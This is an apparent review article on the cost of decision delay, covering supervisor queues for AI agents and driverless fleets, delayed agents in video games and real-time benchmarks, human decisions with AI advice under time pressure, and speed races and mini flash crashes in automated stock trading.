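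Suppose, for example, that a remote operator is watching a car travelling at 20 metres a second. If the picture is half a second old, the car is 10 metres ahead of where it appears. Software can correct for this by assuming a steady speed. But if the car has been braking hard during the delay, at 8 metres per second squared, the corrected position is wrong by 1 metre with a half-second delay and by 16 metres with a two-second delay, because the error grows with the square of the delay.

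Prediction is harder when another person or machine is choosing its own actions. Firoiu and colleagues note that an opponent greatly complicates the modelling, and that a tiny difference in distance can decide whether an attack hits or misses. Liotet and colleagues' bounds assume that small differences in the state have small effects, so they are little help when a small difference decides whether a car reaches a gap or misses it. The bounds also assume that the delay is constant and that the agent knows how long it is. Neither is true of a person, whose next decision might take two seconds or twenty.

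### Queues for a shared team

When one team serves many machines, a request may have to wait before anyone looks at it, and decision latency includes that wait. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, uses a standard formula for the average wait:

$$W = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

Here *λ* is the number of requests per hour, *c* the number of people, *μ* the number of requests each person can handle per hour, and *P*wait the chance that everyone is busy. The denominator is the team's spare capacity, so the wait grows very quickly as spare capacity approaches zero.

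The table applies the formula to a hypothetical team of ten supervisors who average two minutes per request. Together they can handle 300 requests an hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 80% | 25 seconds |
| 270 | 90% | 1.3 minutes |
| 285 | 95% | 3.3 minutes |
| 297 | 99% | 19 minutes |
| 330 | 110% | Keeps growing: about 6 minutes after one hour and 24 after four |

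A short surge in requests can cause delays long after it ends. Suppose that the team can handle 300 requests an hour and normally receives 240 from a fleet of vehicles. If a power cut doubles the requests for half an hour, the team falls behind by 90, and the newest request has to wait 18 minutes. After the power returns, the team can reduce the backlog by only 60 requests an hour, so it needs another hour and a half to catch up. A backlog of requests from Waymo's driverless taxis built up in 2025. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, so it is too optimistic for machines that share the same software and streets and may all get stuck at once.

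*SARC* calls oversight too slow when the average wait is longer than the period in which someone can still undo the action cheaply. In its example, the system refuses an AI agent's purchase of €50,000 or more if no one approves it within ten minutes. The average is too lenient a test because some requests wait much longer. At 285 requests an hour, the invented team's average wait is 3.3 minutes, but about 7% of requests wait more than ten. Automatic refusal prevents unapproved purchases, but it will also block some sound ones because no supervisor is free in time.

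Some requests can't wait at all. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, consider remote supervisors for driverless cars that are merging onto a motorway. If no supervisor is free, the car merges unsupervised. With *k* supervisors, the share of requests this affects is

$$P_k = \frac{(\lambda/\mu)^k / k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k} (\lambda/\mu)^i / i!}$$

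At 240 requests an hour, the hypothetical team of ten would miss 12% of them, and it would need 15 supervisors to bring this below 1%. Two regions that each had this workload would need 30 supervisors if they worked separately but only 25 if they shared one team, because their busy moments would rarely coincide.

Hickert and colleagues simulated a day's traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties, with cars that followed fixed driving rules. They found that remote supervision would need over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car. However, their formula accounts only for whether a supervisor is free, not for the time the supervisor needs to understand the scene, which may be most of the time available in a merge.

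How much the handling times vary also affects the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study people who review the output of generative AI, and use this formula for a single reviewer or a team treated as one:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+v^2}{2} \times \text{average handling time}$$

The share of capacity in use is *ρ*, and *v* is the standard deviation of the handling times divided by their average.

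Suppose a person needs 10 minutes on average to do a task by hand, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. With AI, the person spends 2 minutes checking a draft, but one draft in ten has a hidden error that later takes 50 minutes to repair. This reduces the average time per task to 7 minutes. At three tasks an hour, however, AI increases the average wait from 5.5 minutes to 10.5, because a long repair delays every task behind it. At 5.7 tasks an hour, AI instead cuts the average wait from 104 minutes to 39. At that rate, a person working by hand is busy almost all the time, so reducing the average time per task matters more than avoiding the occasional long repair.

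Bartolucci and Vivo's mathematical model also predicts that a rational reviewer with a growing queue will check fewer drafts and spend less time on each, though they did not observe reviewers doing this. Overload would then cause more errors as well as longer waits, and a manager who measured only the waits would miss the added errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

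### When delay costs nothing

A delay doesn't reduce performance if nothing is waiting for the decision. When a batch of chemicals has to cool for an hour before the next step, an inspector who takes 40 minutes to approve it doesn't hold up production.

When a machine is waiting for a human decision, the delay leaves performance unaffected only if four conditions hold. The slowest likely decision, including any time in a queue, must fit within the time budget. The machine must be in a safe state, where it stays put or settles by itself. Its waiting must not harm anyone else, as a car stopped across a junction might. The action must still be right when it takes effect, either because people can predict the situation or because the same action suits every situation that might arise, as shutting a machine down often does.

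Delay may also reduce performance only slightly when the situation changes little during the delay. Liotet and colleagues trained an agent to trade euros for dollars minute by minute, with each order delayed by ten seconds. The agent still made money on 2019 prices, although the test left out trading fees.

A delay that is harmless with one machine may cause losses with many. Suppose a tank will overflow in two hours and an operator needs five minutes to deal with it. The operator can safely wait an hour before starting. But if a storm sets 30 such tanks filling at once, the operator can deal with only 24 in time, and the other six overflow.

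## What do controlled experiments with AI show?

An experimenter can slow an AI agent by a known amount and change nothing else. Most experiments of this kind use video games, where a program keeps score and the same match can run many times. The agents learned to play rather than following fixed rules.

An agent with an added action delay makes the same sort of choice, but later. A person who takes longer might be checking an instrument or might just be distracted. Slowing an agent therefore isolates the effect of delay but doesn't test human judgement. Experiments on people working with AI do test it, though few measure the harm caused by waiting.

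### Game-playing agents at human speed

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game in which each player tries to knock the other off a platform. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, trained an agent for two weeks against earlier copies of itself and took it to two tournaments. It knocked out ten ranked professionals 65 times in total and was knocked out 36 times. The agent reacted in 33 ms, while a person needs more than 200 ms, and the researchers acknowledged this advantage as the main criticism of their result.

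They then delayed each action. Agents remained fairly strong with a delay of two or four frames, but performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames. At 60 frames a second, six to ten frames is roughly 100 to 170 ms, which is still shorter than a human reaction time.

The researchers suspected that much of this loss arose because the delay made training harder. An agent learns by connecting its actions with the rewards that follow, and a longer gap between them makes it harder to tell which action earned the reward. If the researchers are right, the drop overstates what an already skilled player would lose by acting a tenth of a second late.

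Firoiu and colleagues measured the effect of delay more systematically in their 2018 paper. They trained agents on six Atari games for 200 million frames each, with delays from 0 to 333 ms in steps of 67 ms. Longer delays significantly lowered scores in five of the games and had mixed effects in the sixth, Ms. Pacman. In Melee, they trained agents for a day against the game's built-in opponent with delays of 0, 50, 100, 200 and 250 ms. Agents with longer delays learned more slowly and had lower rewards by the end. The delay very likely caused these differences, since little else varied. However, each agent learned under its own delay, so the results combine the effect of delay on learning with its effect on play.

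The learned predictive model, which estimates the state of the game when an action will take effect, helped only against good opponents. With a 200 ms delay, predictive agents did slightly worse than a non-predictive one against the easily exploited built-in opponent because the model slowed their training. When the agents trained against one another, the one that predicted across the whole delay won by a wide margin, but predicting across only half the delay wasn't enough.

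The last test was a series of matches against Professor Pro, the top player in the UK and 41st in the world.

| Action delay | Predictive model | Training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | No | 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 200 ms | Yes | 3 days | 3 | 5 |
| 233 ms | Yes | 10 days | 2 | 5 |

The training times were unequal, but at 200 ms the agent that lost every game had trained longer, so training time can't explain why the predictive agent did better. The comparison between the two predictive agents is unreliable, though, because the one with the longer delay also had an extra week of training. There were also so few games that, if the two agents at 200 ms had been equally good, the predictive one would still have taken all three wins about 15% of the time. The agents' results against one another are better evidence that prediction helps.

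The matches don't show how much the delay weakened the agent, because no undelayed agent played Professor Pro. The undelayed agent of 2017 came out ahead of a player ranked 16th, which hints that the delay had a large effect, but that agent also differed in its training and design.

Several well-known agents from the following years handled human-like delays much better. *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained at Google's DeepMind laboratory to play capture the flag. Even with a delay of about a quarter of a second, the agents won most of their games against strong human players. In 2018 OpenAI raised the reaction time of OpenAI Five, its team of agents for the strategy game Dota 2, from 80 to 200 ms and saw no sign of a change in play. It attributed the team's strength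 more to coordination than to reflexes. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in 2019.

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner test by retraining Sony's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, with delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms. All three versions still beat the best human lap time. The delay probably did so little harm because a car alone on a track is much easier to predict than an opponent in a fighting game.

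Two other well-known results are weaker evidence about delay. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019 with both a delay and limits on how often it could act, so its matches don't isolate the effect of reaction time. In results published in 2023, the racing drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It responded in about 40 ms, compared with about 220 ms for expert pilots, but it raced without having its reactions slowed, so the races don't show how much of its advantage came from reacting sooner.

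### Old information and missed turns

A slow agent acts on old information, and it also acts less often because it can't begin its next decision until it finishes the current one. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) separated these two effects in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*.

Researchers ran Game Boy and Atari games at normal speed, with the agent's character doing nothing until its next action arrived. In Tetris, agents that made one decision at a time did no better than random play once their networks had a million or more parameters (the numbers a network learns). The researchers then ran several copies of each agent in rotation, each starting its decision a moment after the one before. Each decision still took just as long, but with enough copies, a decision was completed on every frame, and much larger networks could play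 well.

Rotation eliminates missed turns, but each action is still based on an old view of the game. How much this hurt performance depended on how predictable the game was. In Krull, which is predictable, agents scored above human level even with a significant delay. They struggled to match human performance in Boxing, where the opponent moves erratically. The researchers varied network size as well as delay, but their early tests suggested that a small network with the same added delay performed about as well as a large one.

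The same reasoning should apply to human supervisors. A larger team can make decisions more often, but each decision still takes just as long to take effect.

*FutureRTC* (2026) isolates the harm from old information more directly, using learned models that control robots. In one test, the researchers gave a delayed model the observation and robot position from the moment its actions would start, and the actions already under way. Its success rate matched the delay-free rate at every delay tested. A real controller can't have this information in advance, so their method predicts it, which adds only three or four milliseconds of computing. The result is consistent with Liotet and colleagues' theory that a delayed agent loses reward because it lacks information about the current state.

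Physical robots can fail more abruptly. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) reports 480 robot trials on six tasks, some with an extra 100 or 200 ms of delay. With either delay, two of the control methods made the robot oscillate so violently that its protective stop triggered. The other methods could still run with the same delays, so the way a controller combines late commands also mattered.

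### Language models against a running clock

Agents built on large language models often take several seconds to choose an action, which is closer to a human supervisor's timescale than the delays in the earlier game experiments. Most tests of these agents pause the task while the model chooses, so the results don't show how the delay affects performance.

In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 50 tasks with and without the pause. Thirty were web tasks, such as winning a live auction, and 20 were games. They also used a third clock, which added a one-second delay for every 64 tokens (word fragments) a model generated, including its reasoning. A model that generated 640 tokens therefore acted ten seconds late, however fast its computer was. The table shows the share of tasks that two models completed at high reasoning effort.

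| Model | Clock paused | Fixed charge per token | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

The model, tasks and reasoning effort were the same within each row, so the difference is due to time. Even on the standardized clock, both models lost more than half of their successes, so a faster connection or computer would recover only part of the loss.

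More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was paused. When the clock was running, more reasoning helped some and hurt others, because any improvement in the choice had to outweigh the extra delay.

Tang and colleagues also gave the tasks to 27 people. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and succeeded 72% of the time, while the agents took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds between actions and the best agent succeeded 32% of the time. On the web tasks, people succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 52% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, probably because people took longer than the model to read and understand unfamiliar rules. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because people and models also differ in knowledge.

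Time pressure can also reverse the ranking of two agents. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on six games: GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, and Jev, a decision model that picks from a list of options in about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. With the games running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.5. In one game of Snake, a left turn was safe when the model saw the board, but the response took 824 ms and the snake moved every 667 ms. The snake had moved down a row by the time it turned, and the turn killed it.

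The fast models still played poorly, however. None of the 13 models that Pan and colleagues tested averaged more than 17 points. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by answering quickly when nothing is changing. On 78,362 questions, Jev was right 72.6% of the time and typically answered in 0.3 seconds, while Claude Opus 5.5 was right 81.1% of the time and typically answered in 2.3 seconds. Taking two more seconds to answer more accurately is worthwhile on a fixed question, but the same delay may lose the game in Snake.

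In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed a model by storing increasing shares of its numbers in four bits instead of eight, which makes it faster but lowers its quality. They tested it in a simulated stock market and in the fighting game Street Fighter, where it played 40 matches against the slower, uncompressed version.

| Share of layers in four bits | Trading: response time | Trading: daily return | Street Fighter: response time | Street Fighter: matches won |
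|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | not reported | not reported | 200 ms | 80% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |

A little compression helped because the gain in speed outweighed the loss in quality. Further compression ruined the decisions. In Street Fighter, a character's move takes about 200 ms, so responding faster than that brought no benefit.

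The Street Fighter results in the first row come closest to isolating speed, since storing the model in eight bits loses almost no quality. The uncompressed opponent took 349 ms per response, and the eight-bit version won nearly three-quarters of its matches by being 127 ms faster. The trading results are weaker evidence because they cover two stocks on one day in August 2024. The researchers also wrote the rule that gave faster agents better prices, so the size of the advantage partly reflects their assumption.

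Delay has less effect on who wins when both sides are equally slow than when only one is delayed, as in the Street Fighter matches. *OmniGameArena* (2026) counted each model's thinking time against the game clock in head-to-head matches, which left each player with about 18 actions per game instead of the usual allowance of about 42. Scores fell and draws became frequent, but the ranking of the agents changed little.

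Researchers have also tried to keep slow reasoning without making the agent wait for it. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) runs a quick reactive process and a slow planning process side by side, and the combination beat either one alone as tasks got harder and time got shorter. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) instead trains an agent in real time, under time pressure that starts low and increases.

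Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1-sol, which was too slow to be useful as a player, to coach Jev instead. It studied Jev's failures between games, tried corrections with the game paused and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games. Written advice without the practice runs brought no improvement. Because a model wrote the instructions, the result doesn't show that people could write equally good ones.

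### People deciding with AI advice under time pressure

In these experiments the person makes the decision and an AI system gives advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people online to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The researchers programmed the simulated adviser to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With half marks for inferior choices, it would have scored 70% on its own.

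The main experiment randomly assigned 316 people to work with or without a timer that recommended finishing each puzzle within a minute. One group had no advice, one saw the advice first, one had to answer before seeing it, and one got a mixture. The last column below gives the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed.

| Advice | Timer | Score | Time per puzzle | Followed poor advice |
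|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 s | n/a |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 s | n/a |
| Shown first | No | 77% | 76 s | 41% |
| Shown first | Yes | 74% | 41 s | 59% |
| Shown after own answer | No | 79% | 79 s | 36% |
| Shown after own answer | Yes | 76% | 55 s | 44% |

Time pressure lowered people's scores by 15 points without advice, but by only about 3 with it. However, people who saw the advice first and had a timer followed poor recommendations much more often (last column). Their scores held up because the adviser was usually right. The same habit would do more harm with a worse adviser, or one that fails on the cases that matter most.

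This experiment measures how hurrying affects judgement but not the harm from delay, because the alien patients didn't get sicker while they waited. The table can be used to estimate the trade-off between speed and accuracy. People without advice earned about 0.46 points a minute without the timer and 0.70 with it, while those who saw advice first earned about 0.61 and 1.08. Hurrying is better when patients are queuing and a wrong medicine does little harm, but taking more care is probably better when a wrong medicine can kill.

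In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the researchers switched the timer on and off between five-minute blocks. People who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, so brief time pressure can change how someone works afterwards. The researchers designed the main experiment to avoid this carryover effect.

Time pressure also harmed some people's performance more than others'. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a more reliant half, who followed poor advice more often, and a less reliant half. In the more reliant half, hurried people working on hard puzzles scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The researchers found this while exploring the data and hadn't predicted it, so it needs to be replicated. With or without a timer, only the less reliant half scored higher than both unaided people and the AI alone.

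### When the advice arrives late

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) varied when people received an AI's advice. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets viewed dim terrain from a simulated drone and had 2.5 seconds to say whether each object was a target. The colour of a marker showed the AI's classification. In some blocks the colour appeared immediately and the AI was right 78% of the time. In others it appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and the AI was right 90% of the time. The AI was again simulated, with a programmed error rate.

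When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice instantly were right 50% of the time, and people who received it late were right 61% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to the delay, which lets people form their own view before seeing the advice.

The experiment can't prove this, though it may well be true, because it changed the adviser's speed and accuracy together. People were right 87% of the time when the fast adviser was right and 90% when the slow one was. Over all trials, that works out to about 79% with the fast adviser and 87% with the slow one. If the slow adviser had been right only 78% of the time and people had treated its advice in the same way, their overall accuracy would have been about 84%. So roughly 3 or 4 points of the 8-point difference come from better advice. The rest comes from how people used the advice, and the delay is a likely cause, because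 people usually defer more to a reliable adviser and here they deferred less.

The evidence is thin, though. The slow adviser would have made only about 15 mistakes per person. The researchers also report that simulated teams of eight were 100% accurate when the slow adviser was wrong and 74% accurate when the fast one was wrong. But they made all 24,310 teams by recombining the answers of the same 17 people, so team members could not discuss anything. The experiment also can't show how harmful a late human decision is, since everyone faced the same deadline.

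Time pressure can even make people rely less on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise. Giving people less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less, presumably because they kept their first answer. Giving them less time for the first answer had no consistent effect. People seem more likely to stay with whichever answer is already in place when time runs out, whether it came from them or the AI.

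### Approval compared with veto

A few older experiments compare a human in the loop ("management by consent") with a human on the loop ("management by exception"). In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002), 12 people supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. They worked under management by consent, management by exception and manual control. The automation was scripted, and the researchers made 5% of its suggestions wrong for half of the participants.

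Consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives, which is evidence that waiting for a person does not always slow a system enough to make it worse. But under exception, the machine doesn't have to wait and the operator doesn't have to look at every suggestion, so the experiment measures the combined effect of delay and attention. It also used no more than four drones, and consent should perform worse as the number of requests approaches the operator's capacity.

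Human consent is a weaker safeguard when time is short. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly simulated descents in which an instruction from air traffic control, or the rule-based automation's way of carrying it out, conflicted with what the flight required. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation's plan go ahead, especially under time pressure. Because the researchers varied time pressure separately, the experiment shows that hurrying makes the pilots' check less reliable, but it doesn't show what would have been lost by taking longer to check.

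### Teams compared with people or AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), the largest summary of experiments on human-AI teams, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was modest, at about 0.23 standard deviations. Teams tended to fall short when making decisions and to do better when creating something.

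Adding the AI tended to help when people alone outperformed it. But adding a person to an AI that outperformed people tended to make the result worse, probably because people often can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

This suggests that in a fast system where the machine is already more accurate than the person, a human decision could reduce quality as well as take time. But most of these experiments scored the answers without penalizing delay, so the average doesn't show how much of any loss would come from delay. It also describes people who took part in every decision. A supervisor who steps in only for rare, dangerous cases might do better or worse, and an average over ordinary cases would barely reflect the difference.

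## How much is speed worth in automated trading?

Experiments measure how many points or games are lost because of a delay. In stock trading, a delay costs money, and researchers can estimate how much from exchange records. They can rarely tell from those records how a trading program makes decisions, because firms keep their programs secret. Some programs may use learned models, but the fastest trades need only a simple reaction, which a fixed rule can produce.

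### How a race works

An order book is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell a share. Each offer has a price and a quantity and stays on the list until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. If news changes what the share is worth, an offer at the old price becomes a stale quote.

Suppose firm A is offering to sell 100 shares at £10.00. The price of a US stock index contract jumps in Chicago, and anyone following both markets can tell that the shares are now worth £10.02. Firm A's computer sends a cancellation, while computers at firms B and C send orders to buy at £10.00. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. B's order arrives first and buys all 100 shares. C's order arrives 8 microseconds (millionths of a second) later, when there is nothing left to buy. A's cancellation arrives 40 microseconds after B's order, and the exchange rejects it. B has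 gained £2 at A's expense.

Economists call this latency arbitrage. B had no private information, since A and C saw the same price change. If A expects to lose races like this regularly, it will widen its spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices, to protect itself. Investors who were not in the race then pay more to trade.

### What the races cost investors

Most market data leave out failed orders, so a race looks like an ordinary trade. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the error messages that losers receive. The roughly 2.2 billion messages covered the 350 largest UK stocks over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for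 one to be a response to another, usually within about 200 microseconds.

On average, the first loser in a race was 79 microseconds behind the winner. For a typical FTSE 100 stock, a day's races lasted 0.043 seconds in total but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. The researchers found 537 races a day in the average FTSE 100 stock, too many to be coincidence. If messages arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would fall close enough together to count as a race.

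Six firms won 82% of the races. Other participants had posted 58% of the shares traded in races but took only about 20%, so much of the money went from slower traders to faster ones.

The average race was worth only about £2. The winners' profits came to about 0.005% of the value of all trading outside races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. That is negligible for a household but adds up to about £60 million a year in the UK. The researchers calculate that eliminating the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. Applying the UK rate to trading volumes elsewhere gives a worldwide total of about $5 billion a year for shares alone.

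These estimates depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

| Longest gap allowed | Share of trading value in races | Implied fall in trading costs | Worldwide profits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Too short for a response (main estimate) | 21% | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3,000 microseconds | 44% | 42% | $8.4 billion |

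A longer gap includes slower firms that were still trying to win the race, but may also include traders who were responding to the first trade. The worldwide figures are even less certain because they assume that races cost the same share of trading everywhere as they did in London in 2015.

### Being faster than the others

In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) studied 16 high-frequency trading firms, which use computers to trade rapidly on their own account. The data covered trades in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. For each month, they ranked the firms by how quickly each could send a new order after someone traded with one of its standing offers.

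Firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day from trading. Being in the top five added about 15,500 kronor, and being the fastest added another 24,600. The fastest firm therefore earned nearly five times as much as firms outside the top five.

Once the researchers accounted for rank, a firm's absolute speed no longer predicted its revenue. A firm that reacts in 50 microseconds does well if its rivals need 100 and badly if they need 10. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10 over the five years, but revenue stayed just as concentrated in a few firms. The fast firms earned about the same per krona traded as the others, so their advantage came from winning more trades rather than choosing better ones.

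A fast firm might also have better programs or staff, which would make speed look more valuable than it is. To check this, Baron and colleagues studied two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered a faster connection. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down, and revenue rose more among the three that moved up. With only seven firms, this evidence is suggestive at best, but it agrees with the larger comparison.

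The study measured revenue, and a faster firm may spend more on equipment. Public financial accounts suggest that this spending doesn't cancel the advantage. In 2014, fixed costs were between 18% and 27% of trading revenue at three large firms, and the firm with the most revenue was in the middle of that range.

Not every firm tries to be the fastest. A few of the 16 took around half a second to react, far too long to win a race. Some firms may use their computing power to analyse news or other traders' orders instead.

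### What people still decide

People are too slow to take part in these races. Even the average simple reaction time in Woods and colleagues' test, 231 milliseconds, is nearly 3,000 times the average gap between winner and loser in London, so neither training nor better equipment would make a person competitive.

People decide in advance which price changes a trading program should react to, how many shares it may buy and how much it may lose before it stops. They also decide whether a faster connection is worth the money.

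Investors still decide what to own, even if a program carries out the trades. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms handled 92% of US share trading in 2019 and that human brokers, working through computer systems, handled the other 8%. A pension fund manager who spends a week choosing between two companies isn't competing with firms that hold shares for seconds. Races between fast traders cost the fund a little through wider spreads, and deciding faster wouldn't avoid that cost.

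Human delay matters when a person posts an offer at a fixed price and then stops watching. The offer can go stale at any moment, and a fast firm will take it long before the owner reacts. Someone who accepts a price already displayed avoids this risk but pays the spread.

### Is the race wasteful?

A firm that wins a race makes money, but the market as a whole gains very little, because no investor makes a better decision when a price is correct a few microseconds earlier. If B's order had arrived 8 microseconds later, C would have bought the shares and the price would have adjusted almost as soon.

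Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the market for the race for speed. Exchanges process messages continuously and one at a time, so even if every firm sees the news simultaneously and has identical equipment, one message still comes first. Each firm can profit from a tiny lead, and its rivals then have to spend money to catch up. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, mention a $300 million cable project intended to save 5 milliseconds across the Atlantic. If all the leading firms pay to use such a cable, none gains an advantage over the others.

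Baron and colleagues' results fit this argument, since speed rank predicted revenue and absolute speed did not. But neither they nor Aquilina and colleagues measured how much the whole industry spends on speed, so the size of the waste is uncertain.

The argument also applies only to the race for the last few microseconds, not to automated trading in general. Aquilina and colleagues note that trading costs fell as computers replaced trading floors, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Speed can also help firms that post offers, because they can withdraw stale prices sooner. Baron and colleagues found that the fastest firms did better both on their standing offers and on the offers they took, though some of the benefit to standing offers is protection from other fast firms.

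### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, then carry out all possible trades at a single price.

In the earlier example, A would usually have time to cancel before the auction. If A didn't cancel, B and C would have to compete on price rather than speed, which would push the price towards £10.02 and leave A with most of the £2. A lead of 10 microseconds would help only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction. With ten auctions a second, about one piece of news in 10,000 would arrive then.

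A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange delays some messages. If it adds a 100-microsecond delay to orders that accept an offer but lets cancellations through immediately, A's cancellation beats B's order by 60 microseconds. Delaying both kinds of message equally would leave B in front. The drawback of a one-sided delay is that an offer's owner can withdraw it after an ordinary investor has tried to accept it.

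The London data roughly indicate how long a speed bump would need to be. Within the main study's short window, only about 30% of races included an attempt to cancel. When the researchers extended the window to 3 milliseconds, the number of races with such an attempt nearly tripled, while the number of all races in FTSE 100 stocks rose by only about half. Many owners thus seem to try to cancel but miss the short window. A delay of a few hundred microseconds might protect the fastest owners but leave many others exposed. However, some of the late cancellations may be reactions to the race itself, in which case this comparison overstates the delay that owners need.

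The evidence that races harm the people who post offers is fairly strong. In London, they lost money on average when their offers traded in a race and made a little on other trades, whether or not they were among the fastest firms. There is weaker evidence that either remedy would work. The calculated 17% saving depends on the races disappearing and the firms that post offers passing on the full benefit. The exchange traded continuously throughout the study, so its records contain no evidence of how firms would adapt to batch auctions or a speed bump.

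Several exchanges have proposed speed bumps, including the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016 and the London Metal Exchange in 2019. Aquilina and colleagues observed in 2021 that regulators had ruled on individual proposals but had not reached a broad consensus on what to do about the races.

### Did outrunning people make markets dangerous?

Fast programs may make markets unstable, which would be a more serious problem than wasteful races. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues counted 18,520 ultrafast extreme events in US stocks from 2006 to 2011, or more than ten per trading day. In each, a stock's price moved more than 0.8% in one direction within 1.5 seconds, over more than ten trades. The researchers argued that the market had changed from a mix of people and machines to an all-machine system in which such events were frequent.

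These events happen too fast for anyone to understand and stop them. But this does not show that machine speed causes them, and other researchers explain them differently.

Golub and colleagues blame the order-routing rules. US rules generally prevent a trade from bypassing a better price on another exchange, but they protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader using an intermarket sweep order can send orders for those protected offers while taking offer after offer on one exchange at steadily worse prices. The price there can collapse even though other exchanges still have better offers further down their lists. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, 57 of them marked as sweep orders, and then immediately returned to their earlier price.

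Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four turbulent months in 2008 and 2010. About 68% began with sweep orders, another 5% began with a related kind of automatic routing, and 27% fitted neither pattern. These figures don't show how many events a different rule would have prevented, and they don't rule out a role for fast traders. The researchers suspect that high-frequency firms sent most of the orders, since ordinary investors can't use sweep orders directly.

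Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, tested whether these events require trading programs to react to one another. If they do, the price should move in many small steps as each program responds to the last. A single large order would instead cause a big jump, though it could still produce more than ten trades by using up many standing offers. They looked for such jumps in 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008.

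They concluded that large orders were the main cause of at least 60% of the events. That figure depends on a generous test, in which one order had to move the best available price by at least 0.5%. This happened in 57% of the falls and 60% of the rises. A single order met the full 0.8% threshold in only 40% of the falls and 45% of the rises. The data also had timestamps only to the nearest second, which is coarse for events this short.

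Even by the lower figures, many events could have happened without a chain reaction between machines. A person or a program could have sent the large order.

Henrichs and colleagues used more precise times and studied 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two years. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 occurred on 28 January, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy shares back. American Airlines shares accounted for 444 of those 492. Without those 444, the 2021 total is 1,017, still nearly twice the 2014 total.

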